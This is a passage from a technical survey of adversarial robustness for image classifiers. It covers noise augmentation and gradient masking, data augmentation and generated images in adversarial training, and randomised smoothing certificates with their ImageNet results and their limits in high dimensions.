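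Shafahi and colleagues also looked at how the noise changed the networks. To first order, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that swaps two classes is the gap between their scores divided by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of the difference between their gradients. Adversarial training reduced both the score gap and the gradient difference, but the gradient difference far more. Noise augmentation mostly widened the score gap and reduced the gradient difference only slightly. The factor p(1 − p) would encourage this, because a wider gap makes the network more confident and so lowers the noise penalty.

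They then combined noise with two techniques that limit confidence. Label smoothing trains the network towards a softened target, such as 90% for the correct class with the rest shared among the others. Logit squeezing adds a penalty on large scores. Under the white-box attack, MNIST networks trained with either technique but no noise had 0% accuracy, while the best networks trained with noise for the same number of steps reached about 79%. On CIFAR-10, one network trained with logit squeezing and a σ of 30 brightness steps had 90.5% clean accuracy. Under two versions of a 20-step attack at the usual limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 52.3% and 49.7%, compared with 45.8% and 46.9% for an adversarially trained network with 87.3% clean accuracy. The combination may help because, in the formula, holding p away from 1 keeps the noise penalty active.

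Those figures depended heavily on the attack. When Shafahi and colleagues increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 40.9%, which they acknowledged was lower than the adversarially trained network's accuracy.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, a workshop paper by Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), had already given reason to expect a much larger fall. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own MNIST network with logit squeezing and noise of σ = 0.5. Under a 40-step attack with the usual settings, it kept 70.6% accuracy, close to the 72.4% that Shafahi and colleagues later reported for a similar recipe. Accuracy fell to 5.0% when they used 200 larger steps and took the worst result over 10,000 random starting points. The same attack lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 95.2%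 to 88.0%. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 16/255, stronger attacks cut the accuracy of logit squeezing with noise from 27.0% to 1.7%.

Plots of the loss around individual images showed many small peaks, where attacks that follow the gradient get stuck. Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples are still nearby, but the gradient no longer leads to them. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) produced the same effect on purpose by adding label smoothing and large random starting steps to a low-compute form of adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues did not attack Shafahi's networks, so the true robustness of those networks is unknown. The reported 72% and 79% are probably far above it, given how similar the MNIST recipes were.

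Noise augmentation still works well against the kinds of corruption used in training. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, corrupted between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ran each setting ten times. Corrupting only 10% of them greatly improved accuracy on a fully corrupted test set, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. This held for Gaussian noise, blur, and "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns random pixels black or white. These tests used random corruption and no attacker, so they don't measure worst-case robustness.

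Randomised smoothing relies on classifying noisy images correctly, but training on noise does not always help. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) proved for two-class problems that, without stronger assumptions about the data, noise training cannot be expected to improve the smoothed classifier. They also characterised distributions for which it does.

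Training on noisy data does not always help. Suppose two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds of the same width. The best boundary is the plane halfway between them, and adding Gaussian noise widens both clouds without moving that plane. With enough data, clean and noisy training therefore produce the same classifier and the same smoothed vote. Image networks are different because they perform poorly on noisy inputs unless trained on them.

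### Noise with a chosen shape

If independent noise is weak because it spreads over too many directions, concentrating it in fewer should help. Earlier researchers trained the noise covariance, the matrix that sets how strong the noise is in each direction, by gradient descent along with the weights. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates it from the network's own responses.

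They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST in the normal way. They then attacked the training images and computed the covariance of the resulting changes in the second convolutional layer's activations. Next they froze the network up to that layer, added Gaussian noise with the measured covariance to the layer's output, and retrained the later layers on clean images. The noise stayed on at test time. They compared this with "diagonal" noise, which keeps each unit's own noise strength but drops the correlations between units, and with plain noise of equal strength everywhere. All three kinds of noise had the same total variance.

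The table shows accuracy under attacks of strength 0.16, averaged over ten runs. AutoPGD takes many gradient steps, FGM takes one, and Square uses no gradients.

| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Plain noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| FGM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

With the total amount of noise held fixed, its direction had a large effect on how robust the network was to the strongest gradient attack. But noise at test time also makes the gradients random, which can hinder an attack without making the network less sensitive. An attack that averages its gradients over many noise draws would help separate the two effects.

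Preble and colleagues also estimated the covariance from images with ordinary Gaussian noise and no attack. This worked nearly as well against weak AutoPGD attacks (69% versus 72% at strength 0.04) and better against strong ones (33% versus 25% at strength 0.18). This may be because independent input noise ξ reaches the hidden layer as Jξ, where J is now the Jacobian of the early layers, and is therefore concentrated in the directions those layers amplify most. Rescaling it to a fixed total variance then makes it strong in those directions. If this explanation is right, plain input noise already reaches many of the sensitive hidden directions but is too weak to train the network against them.

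Shaped noise was less effective than adversarial training. At an attack strength of 0.1, the network with full-covariance noise scored 57%, compared with 74% for an adversarially trained one. Plain Gaussian noise at the input generally protected better than shaped noise against weak and moderate attacks, and combining the two did better than either alone in the settings tested. Stronger noise in the hidden layers lowered accuracy on clean images.

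### Cropping and mixing images

The same expansion roughly covers other augmentations. If an augmentation moves an image by a small random amount with mean zero and covariance C, it adds the penalty tr(JCJᵀ) to the squared loss. Independent noise has C = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, which gives σ²F² again. A random crop shifts the picture by a few pixels, so its C covers only the few directions in which shifting changes that picture. Training makes the network less sensitive along those directions but does not directly reduce its sensitivity along the others. Real crops move images too far for the formula to be accurate, but the point about direction should still hold.

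Augmentation reduces average sensitivity. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets and measured sensitivity as the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the output probabilities. Networks trained on shifted copies of the images had lower norms and generalised better. The researchers described this as an average-case measure, distinct from sensitivity to the specific perturbations that attackers use.

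Ordinary augmentation alone gives almost no protection against adversarial attacks. Mosbach and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with standard augmentation on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 53.0% on clean images but 0.4% under an attack that pushed each image towards a random wrong label, with perturbations limited to 16/255. Preble and colleagues found something similar in their hidden-noise experiments, where covariances estimated from most everyday changes to an image gave little or no protection against attacks.

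In adversarial training, the attack supplies the perturbation directions that augmentation misses, so augmentation only has to supply more varied images. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reached 88.7% clean and 57.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the same architecture, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reached 85.3% and 58.0%. On a smaller network, the augmentation method reached 85.7% and 52.5%, compared with 80.2% and 51.1% for the other method. The two methods also differ in other ways, but in these comparisons the one with augmentation had clearly higher clean accuracy and little or no gain in robustness.

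CutMix replaces a rectangle in one image with a piece of another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. Rebuffi and colleagues used it in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Their best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard combined CutMix with adversarial training and extra images from outside the dataset, and has 92.2% clean accuracy and 66.6% robust accuracy.

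### Generated images

The largest gains have come from generating new training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training has to make the network classify correctly throughout a small region around each one. The network can succeed around these images and still fail around new ones, which fits the wider gap between training and test performance that Zhang and colleagues found in adversarial training. A generative model can supply millions more images, and the training algorithm attacks each of these too, so the network learns to resist worst-case changes around many more images.

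RobustBench lists several networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, so comparing them is fairer. The baseline comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Rebuffi and colleagues added a million generated images to the training data, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) added 100 million. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues added 50 million from a newer type of generator. Diffusion models produce images by removing noise step by step.

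| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering the Limits* (2020) | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | 1 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| *Improving Robustness* (2021) | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Going from one million images to 100 million added about two points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues gained another 4.6 points with half as many images, which suggests that the quality of the generator mattered more than the number of images. The papers' training recipes also differed in other ways, so the table doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

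Generated images can also outweigh a large difference in network size. The much smaller PreActResNet-18 reached 58.5% with 100 million generated images, more than the large network reached without any. Wang and colleagues' medium-sized WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.3% with 20 million images, beating the large network trained on 100 million older ones.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but in this series clean accuracy rose along with robustness. More data evidently recovers some of the lost accuracy, though not all of it. In Bunzel's comparison, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% accuracy on clean images, about six points below the best ordinary classifier.

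The current leader, a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained with 300 million generated images and has 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is three points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' network, but it is a larger model and used six times as many images. The earliest adversarially trained network on RobustBench's list, from 2018, has 44.0% robust accuracy.

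Bunzel's highest listed score, 75.28%, is AutoAttack's result for a modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The modification, MeanSparse, adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. An attack that replaces the derivative of this operation with a more useful approximation lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. The score for the network in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points* (2021) fell further, from 71.3% to 64.2%, when RobustBench also tried perturbations made for the network it was based on. Gradient masking can therefore still inflate results near the top of the list, and any of these scores may fall again.

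The figures are much lower on harder datasets. The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench, which Wang and colleagues also trained with 50 million generated images, has 75.2% clean accuracy and 42.7% robust accuracy. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.7% robust accuracy under a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

The newest models on the CIFAR-10 list date from 2024, and Bunzel's July 2026 comparison still relied on them, so stronger unlisted networks may exist. Known attacks that change each value by at most 8 brightness steps succeed against even the top-ranked model on about a fifth of all test images that it would otherwise classify correctly.

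## Gaussian smoothing and its certificate on ImageNet

Training on noise leaves a network open to attack but teaches it to recognise noisy images. Randomised smoothing uses this ability for defence. It takes a vote among the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, and the certified radius depends on the vote shares. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind, and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. In 2019 they used it to certify predictions on full-size ImageNet photographs, which only smoothing methods could do at the time.

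### The vote and its radius

Let f be the base classifier and ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f(x + ε) takes most often. Suppose f returns the top class with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Then g returns the top class at x and at every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

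Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For example, if σ = 0.5 and f classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The theorem holds for any classifier f, including a network of any size or design. This gave smoothing its advantage on ImageNet, because other certification methods had to analyse networks layer by layer and became too loose or too slow on large ones.

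### Why the worst base classifier is linear

In the two-class case with a fixed perturbation δ, the vote at x depends on a cloud of noisy copies centred on x, and the vote at x + δ depends on a second cloud that partly overlaps the first. The only known fact about f is that it returns the correct class on a share pA of the first cloud.

The worst-case f keeps the correct class's share of the first cloud but gives that class as little of the second cloud as possible. To do this, it assigns the correct class the points that are common in the first cloud and rare in the second. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the densities at a point depends only on how far along δ the point lies, so the worst-case f gives the correct class everything up to a certain distance along δ and the wrong class everything beyond. This f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.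 Cohen and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, to prove that no other f with the same share does worse.

The opponent's boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, because a plane there has a share pA of the first cloud behind it. Moving the centre of the cloud towards the plane by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, reduces the correct class's share to

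Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half while ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), the certified radius. In the example with σ = 0.5 and 99% of the vote, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the share to 91% at worst, one of length 1.0 to 63%, and one of length 1.16 can produce a tie. With more than two classes, the opponent also gives the runner-up the region farthest along δ, and R is the distance at which the two shares could become equal.

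The same construction proves that the formula cannot be improved without more information about f. For any perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x and a different top class at x + δ.

A particular smoothed classifier can still be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the base classifier is wrong between −t and t and right everywhere else. For a suitable t, barely more than half of the noisy samples around zero fall outside this interval, so the certified radius at zero is tiny. But moving the input away from zero in either direction increases the right class's share, so no perturbation changes the smoothed classifier's prediction.

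### From a sample of votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many return the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on pA by a method that gives a valid bound at least 99.9% of the time.
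4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The count must use fresh copies because a class chosen for doing well in one sample tends to look stronger in that sample than it is.

The procedure also assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up. This is usually close to the truth, but it misses some certificates. If the top class has 45% of the vote and the runner-up 30%, the theorem allows a radius of about 0.2σ, but the procedure abstains.

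The certified radius depends on the number of samples. With σ = 0.5, it is about 1.14 if 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, close to the ideal 1.16, but only about 0.67 if 99 of 100 agree. If all 100,000 copies agree, they show only that pA is at least 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a base classifier whose prediction never changes. Ten times as many samples would raise this cap to only about 4.35σ.

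In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) list two drawbacks of smoothing. It needs a lot of computation, and its guarantee is only probabilistic. The probabilistic guarantee is a minor problem in practice, because allowing one false certificate in a million, rather than one in a thousand, lowers the cap on the certified radius only from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ. The computation is a serious problem, since Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card.

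Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 0.15 seconds per image and classified 65% of ImageNet images correctly at σ = 0.25. It abstained on 12% because the vote was too close. An attacker can make it abstain, without causing a misclassification, by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied.

### The ImageNet results

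Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same strength of Gaussian noise as they used in the vote, and ran the certification on 500 test images. The table gives the best result at each radius. Standard accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images.

| Radius (ℓ2) | σ | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
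| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(The paper's summary table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2.0. The sampling cap rules this out, since 3.8σ would be only 1.9, and the paper's appendix gives 0% for that setting and 19% for σ = 1.0.)

These were remarkable numbers for a thousand-class problem in 2019. The procedure certified the correct label against every perturbation of length 0.5 for about half the test images. With 500 images, the sampling error is about two percentage points. But the certified perturbations are small. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet image changes each value by about a third of one brightness step, so the certificate provides little information about robustness to the usual ℓ∞ attacks. Later base classifiers have exceeded these figures, especially those that first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion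 denoiser.

Larger radii require stronger noise, which hides more of the image. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered standard accuracy by 23 points. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was still 29% at radius 1.5 but fell to zero at 2.0. It fell because the number of samples limited the largest radius that could be certified, so many of the images certified at 1.5 might have had larger certificates with more samples.

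The noise added for the vote is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector on an ImageNet image has length 97, or 194 times the certified radius of 0.5. An ordinary network can't classify images this noisy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing at σ = 0.5 classified 0.4% of ImageNet images correctly at radius zero without noise augmentation, and 56.5% with it. The vote turns this accuracy under random noise into a guarantee against every perturbation within the certified radius.

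### The same limit in every direction

The certificate can also be understood as a limit on how fast the vote can change as x moves, which is how *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derives Cohen and colleagues' radius. Suppose p(x) is the average, over Gaussian noise around x, of any function with values between 0 and 1, such as one that is 1 when f returns "cat" and 0 otherwise. Then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is Lipschitz in x, changing by at most 1/σ for each unit that x moves.

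A perturbation of length r lowers Φ⁻¹ of the top class's share by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's share by at most the same amount. The gap between them can therefore close only when 2r/σ reaches Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), which happens when r equals the certified radius R.

The transformation by Φ⁻¹ makes the certificate much larger. For σ = 1, the same paper also proves a simpler bound, that the share p changes by at most √(2/π), or about 0.8, per unit. Under this bound, a class with 99% of a two-class vote is certain to keep its majority only within a radius of 0.49/0.8, or about 0.61. With the transformation, the certified radius is 2.33. The simpler bound gives a smaller radius because it does not account for the fact that a share close to 100% can fall only slowly at first.

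The 1/σ limit is the same in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose. An ordinary network has no such guarantee. The limit does not by itself show that smoothing removes sensitive directions altogether.

Linear classifiers show why that is too optimistic, because smoothing leaves their decision boundaries unchanged. If an image is 0.2 from a flat boundary, the correct class gets Φ(0.8), or 79% of the vote, at σ = 0.25 and Φ(0.2), or 58%, at σ = 1.0. The stronger noise brings the vote closer to a tie, but the transformed share (Φ⁻¹ of the vote share) also changes a quarter as fast, so the certified radius is 0.2 either way. The smoothed classifier is still sensitive only along the weight vector, where the transformed share changes at the full rate of 1/σ. It doesn't change at all at right angles to that vector.

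A limit on how fast the vote can change is therefore useful only when the correct class starts with a large majority. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, that class needs 97.7% of the vote. A wide, flat boundary 0.2 away would put 21% of the noisy samples in the wrong class, which rules out the certificate. Smoothing can overcome thin or scattered regions of error near the image, but training has to move broad boundaries farther away.

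### Does certification need exponentially many samples?

Sutton and colleagues argue that methods which use random noise to detect or defend against attacks need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension d. They base this on a bound they derive for the probability that noise from a ball of radius δ crosses a flat boundary at distance m. If δ is fixed, the bound shrinks exponentially as d grows.

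This is a sound criticism of using random noise to search for a base classifier's adversarial examples, but smoothing certificates avoid the problem for two reasons.

One difference is that Sutton and colleagues keep the total length of the noise fixed as the dimension d grows, whereas smoothing keeps σ fixed for each input value, so the total length grows as σ√d. For a boundary at distance m, putting δ = σ√d into their bound gives a value close to ½exp(−m²/2σ²), which does not depend on d. The exact probability that Gaussian noise crosses a flat boundary at that distance is Φ(−m/σ) in any dimension. At σ = 0.25, about one draw in five crosses a flat boundary 0.2 away, whether the image has 3,072 values or 150,528.

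The other is that certification doesn't search for errors. It needs only a lower bound on pA, and a sample with no errors gives the highest possible bound. The certificate also applies to g, so it can be valid even when f has an adversarial example very close to the image. Suppose one noisy copy in a million falls in a small region of error near the image. A sample of 100,000 copies will probably miss that region, but an attacker with access to f may find it easily. At σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.5 can raise the region's share of the vote to at most about 0.3%, so the vote stays correct, but f used without the vote lacks this protection.

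The number of samples needed to certify a radius grows steeply with that radius, measured in multiples of σ. The table gives the number needed for each radius at 99.9% confidence, if the classifier assigns every sample the same class.

| Radius | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 300 |
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |

These figures don't depend on dimension, but the number of samples needed would again grow exponentially with dimension if the noise had to be weak. On ImageNet, noise with a total length of 5 has σ = 0.013, so a radius of 0.5 would be 39σ, and certifying it would take more than 10³²⁹ samples. Smoothing avoids this by using strong noise, which lowers standard accuracy.

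Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's width and height allows the noise level σ and the certified radius to double, because a classifier can halve the noise by averaging each block of four pixels. The allowed change per pixel stays the same, though, since making the same change to each of four times as many pixels also doubles the ℓ2 norm.

### Cheaper certificates

Confidence sequences save computation by letting the procedure stop sampling as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their bounds remain valid however often one checks them, so stopping early doesn't invalidate the certificate. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a 2024 method by Voráček that uses confidence sequences cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was almost unchanged, at 45.6% compared with 45.4%.

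Lin and colleagues' own method needs 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image and no noise augmentation. It uses the Jacobian to approximate the network near the image as a linear function, and works out from this how the noise would spread the class scores. It then fits a simple probability distribution to the scores, draws 100,000 samples from it and puts the top class's share of the samples into Cohen and colleagues' formula. For one network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, this cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 691 seconds to 1.4.

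The reported certified accuracies on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 are very high, at 67.0% for radius zero and 58.2% for radius 0.5. But the samples come from the approximation, so the confidence bound applies to the approximation and not to the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues' error analysis covers the fit of the final distribution when the scores vary little. It doesn't bound the error of the linear approximation, which must hold for noise vectors of length 194. In the same comparison, the real vote of networks trained without noise was right on only 0.4% of images. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires the true probability that f returns a class under noise, and without it the computed radii are unproven estimates.

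In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) prove an explicitly weaker guarantee than the full smoothing certificate. Their method, ProxC, first runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. It then looks for a confidence threshold that images without a certificate rarely exceed. At test time, it runs the network on one noisy copy of the image and approves the prediction if the confidence exceeds the threshold. Choosing the label still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 runs instead of 2,000.

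These are the certified accuracies for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5:

| Radius | Full smoothing | ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% |

ProxC guarantees that the rate at which it approves a prediction changed by an attack will be at most 5% on average over future images, but the rate can be higher for a particular class. This guarantee may be enough for monitoring a large system, but it offers little assurance to someone who depends on one particular prediction.

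The loss at larger radii follows from the 1/σ limit. An attacker can raise ProxC's rate of false approvals, so keeping that rate below 5% under attack requires a much lower rate on clean images. At σ = 0.5, the allowed clean rate is about 2.7% for radius 0.14 and 0.4% for radius 0.5. For radius 0.75 it is below 0.1%, which is too low to establish with the 200 to 500 calibration images used, and ProxC gives no result at that radius. ProxC can also pass the images it rejects to the full certificate. At radius 0.14, this recovered all the certificates lost to the quicker test, using an average of 829 runs per image.

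### Smoothing features instead of votes

The 1/σ limit holds for any score between 0 and 1, so smoothing can protect more than class labels. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to image encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP 2. An encoder converts an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A program can compare this vector with the vectors of captions, or feed it to a language model that answers questions about pictures.

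Their smoothed encoder averages the feature vectors of many noisy copies. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Let S be ½(1 + c), where c is the average cosine between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image. For any perturbation of length r less than σΦ⁻¹(S), the cosine between the smoothed features of the perturbed image and the original features is at least

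2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1.

For example, if c = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the cosine stays at or above 0.5 for perturbations up to length 0.49.

Existing encoders' features change too much under noise for this to give a large radius. With CLIP at σ = 0.5, the average radius within which the cosine stayed at or above 0.5 was only 0.10. Xia and colleagues kept the encoder unchanged and added a small denoising network before it and a feature-correction module after it. This raised the average radius from 0.10 to 0.46 for CLIP and from 0.13 to 0.51 for SigLIP 2.

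A cosine of 0.5 may still be too low to protect a decision. Xia and colleagues also derive a radius for choosing the best-matching caption, which depends on how much better that caption matches than the next best. If an image's features have a cosine of 0.30 with the right caption and 0.25 with the next best, and the two captions have a cosine of 0.70 with each other, then by their formula the choice is safe only while the image's features keep a cosine of about 0.998 with the originals. To get any certificate in this case, the encoder's output would have to stay almost unchanged under noise.

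These proofs cover the features and decisions based on cosines, but not the text a language model writes, so for multimodal language models Xia and colleagues rely on tests with known attacks. They also attacked the protected encoders with full access to every component. Under the stronger of two attacks, 98% of images kept a cosine above 0.5 with CLIP when the perturbation had length 2, compared with 5.4% at length 8.

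## What smoothing cannot certify in high dimensions, and what it costs

Gaussian smoothing certifies perturbations by their ℓ2 norm, but the standard robustness tests limit the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation that changes each of d pixel values by a has an ℓ2 norm of a√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. The table applies this to the usual test limits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column gives the noise level σ needed to certify each limit when the base classifier gets 99% of the noisy copies right.

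| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius from an ℓ2 radius of 1 | Usual test limit | ℓ2 radius needed | σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.6/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | 0.66/255 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 2.6 |

On ImageNet, the noise would need a standard deviation 2.6 times the full brightness range. Three papers from 2020 showed that changing the noise does not remove the factor of √d for ℓ∞. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other kinds of noise would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms.

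### Changing the shape of the noise

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same continuous, symmetric distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The certificate may use only the vote shares pA and pB of the top two classes, with pA at least one half, and it must be valid for every base classifier with those shares.

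Their result covers all the ℓp norms. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the pixel changes, and it approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. Under the assumptions above, the largest ℓp radius that any method can certify is at most

σ / (2√2 d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

The factor that depends on d equals 1 when p = 2, so higher dimension does no harm there. The factor grows with d for every p above 2 and reaches √d for ℓ∞.

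The proof needs just one badly behaved classifier. With two classes and the ℓ∞ norm, it goes as follows:

1. Let the base classifier ignore everything except the sum of the pixel values. It returns the correct class unless the sum exceeds that of the original image by more than s.
2. Noise contributions to the sum partly cancel, so the noise changes the sum by a random amount with standard deviation σ√d. Choose s so that the correct class gets a share pA of the vote. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lands far from its mean, then gives s ≤ σ√d / √(2(1 − pA)).
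3. An attacker adds ε to every pixel value. Nothing cancels, so the sum rises by εd.
4. Once εd exceeds s, more than half of the noisy copies cross the threshold and the prediction changes. The attacker therefore needs an ε just above s/d, which is at most σ / √(2d(1 − pA)).

Because the vote shares cannot rule out this classifier, no valid certificate can exceed that radius.

When the top class gets 99% of the vote, the limit is 7.1σ/√d, and Gaussian noise already certifies 2.3σ/√d. Another independent noise distribution could therefore increase the radius at most about threefold at that vote share, and certifying 4/255 on ImageNet would still require a σ of at least 0.86. The limit becomes loose as pA approaches 1, but for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, Kumar and colleagues prove a second limit that stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate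 even then.

Noise that fills a cube gives very small certified radii for ℓ∞ attacks, even though the allowed perturbations also fill a cube. If each pixel value gets uniform noise between −b and b, a shift of ε in every value leaves only a fraction (1 − ε/2b)^d of the noise cube overlapping its shifted copy. For b = 1 and ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, this fraction is about 10⁻⁵¹⁵. The certified ℓ∞ radius must be below 2b/d, which here is 0.0034 of one brightness step.

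Kumar and colleagues tested whether a different noise distribution might still help by making noisy images easier for networks to classify. They retrained CIFAR-10 networks on several distributions and found that, for a given σ, the choice made almost no difference to the vote share.

They also checked whether larger images compensate, since averaging neighbouring pixels removes noise. When they compared the same CIFAR-10 images at 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, with σ = 0.12, the larger versions were so much easier to classify under noise that the certified radii grew even for p above 2. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, however, at σ = 0.25, the median ℓ2 radius barely grew, so the radii for higher norms fell almost as fast as the formula predicts. Telling ImageNet's thousand classes apart presumably depends on fine detail that averaging would destroy.

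### How much noise any distribution needs

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independent noise and allow any distribution, as long as it is the same for every image. They require a guarantee of the following kind: whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than a share δ of the vote, no perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of up to ε changes the prediction. This must hold for every image and every base classifier. The average squared noise per pixel value is then at least

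ε²d(1 − δ) / (800δ²).

If a statistical test could reliably tell the noise from the same noise shifted by an allowed perturbation, using that test as the base classifier would produce a smoothed classifier that the perturbation fools. The noise must therefore overlap heavily with all its shifted copies. At least d/2 mutually perpendicular perturbations stay within the ℓ∞ limit but have an ℓ2 length of ε√(d/2) or more. The noise has to spread out on that scale along each of them, and adding up the contributions gives the bound.

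For 4/255 on ImageNet, ε√d is 6.1, so if we leave out constants and the dependence on δ, the noise would have to be about six times the full pixel range. The constant of 1/800 changes this estimate considerably. The table shows the root-mean-square noise per pixel value that the theorem requires, in multiples of the pixel range, and the noise that Gaussian smoothing needs for the same guarantee.

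| Lead over the runner-up, δ | Proved minimum | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 48 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 9.0 |
| 98% | 0.03 | 2.6 |

Blum and colleagues proved that the noise must grow as √d, but they did not try to find the best constant. For confident votes, the minimum they proved is small enough for a classifier to tolerate, so the theorem does not by itself rule out a useful certificate at 4/255 on ImageNet.

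### Letting the noise depend on the image

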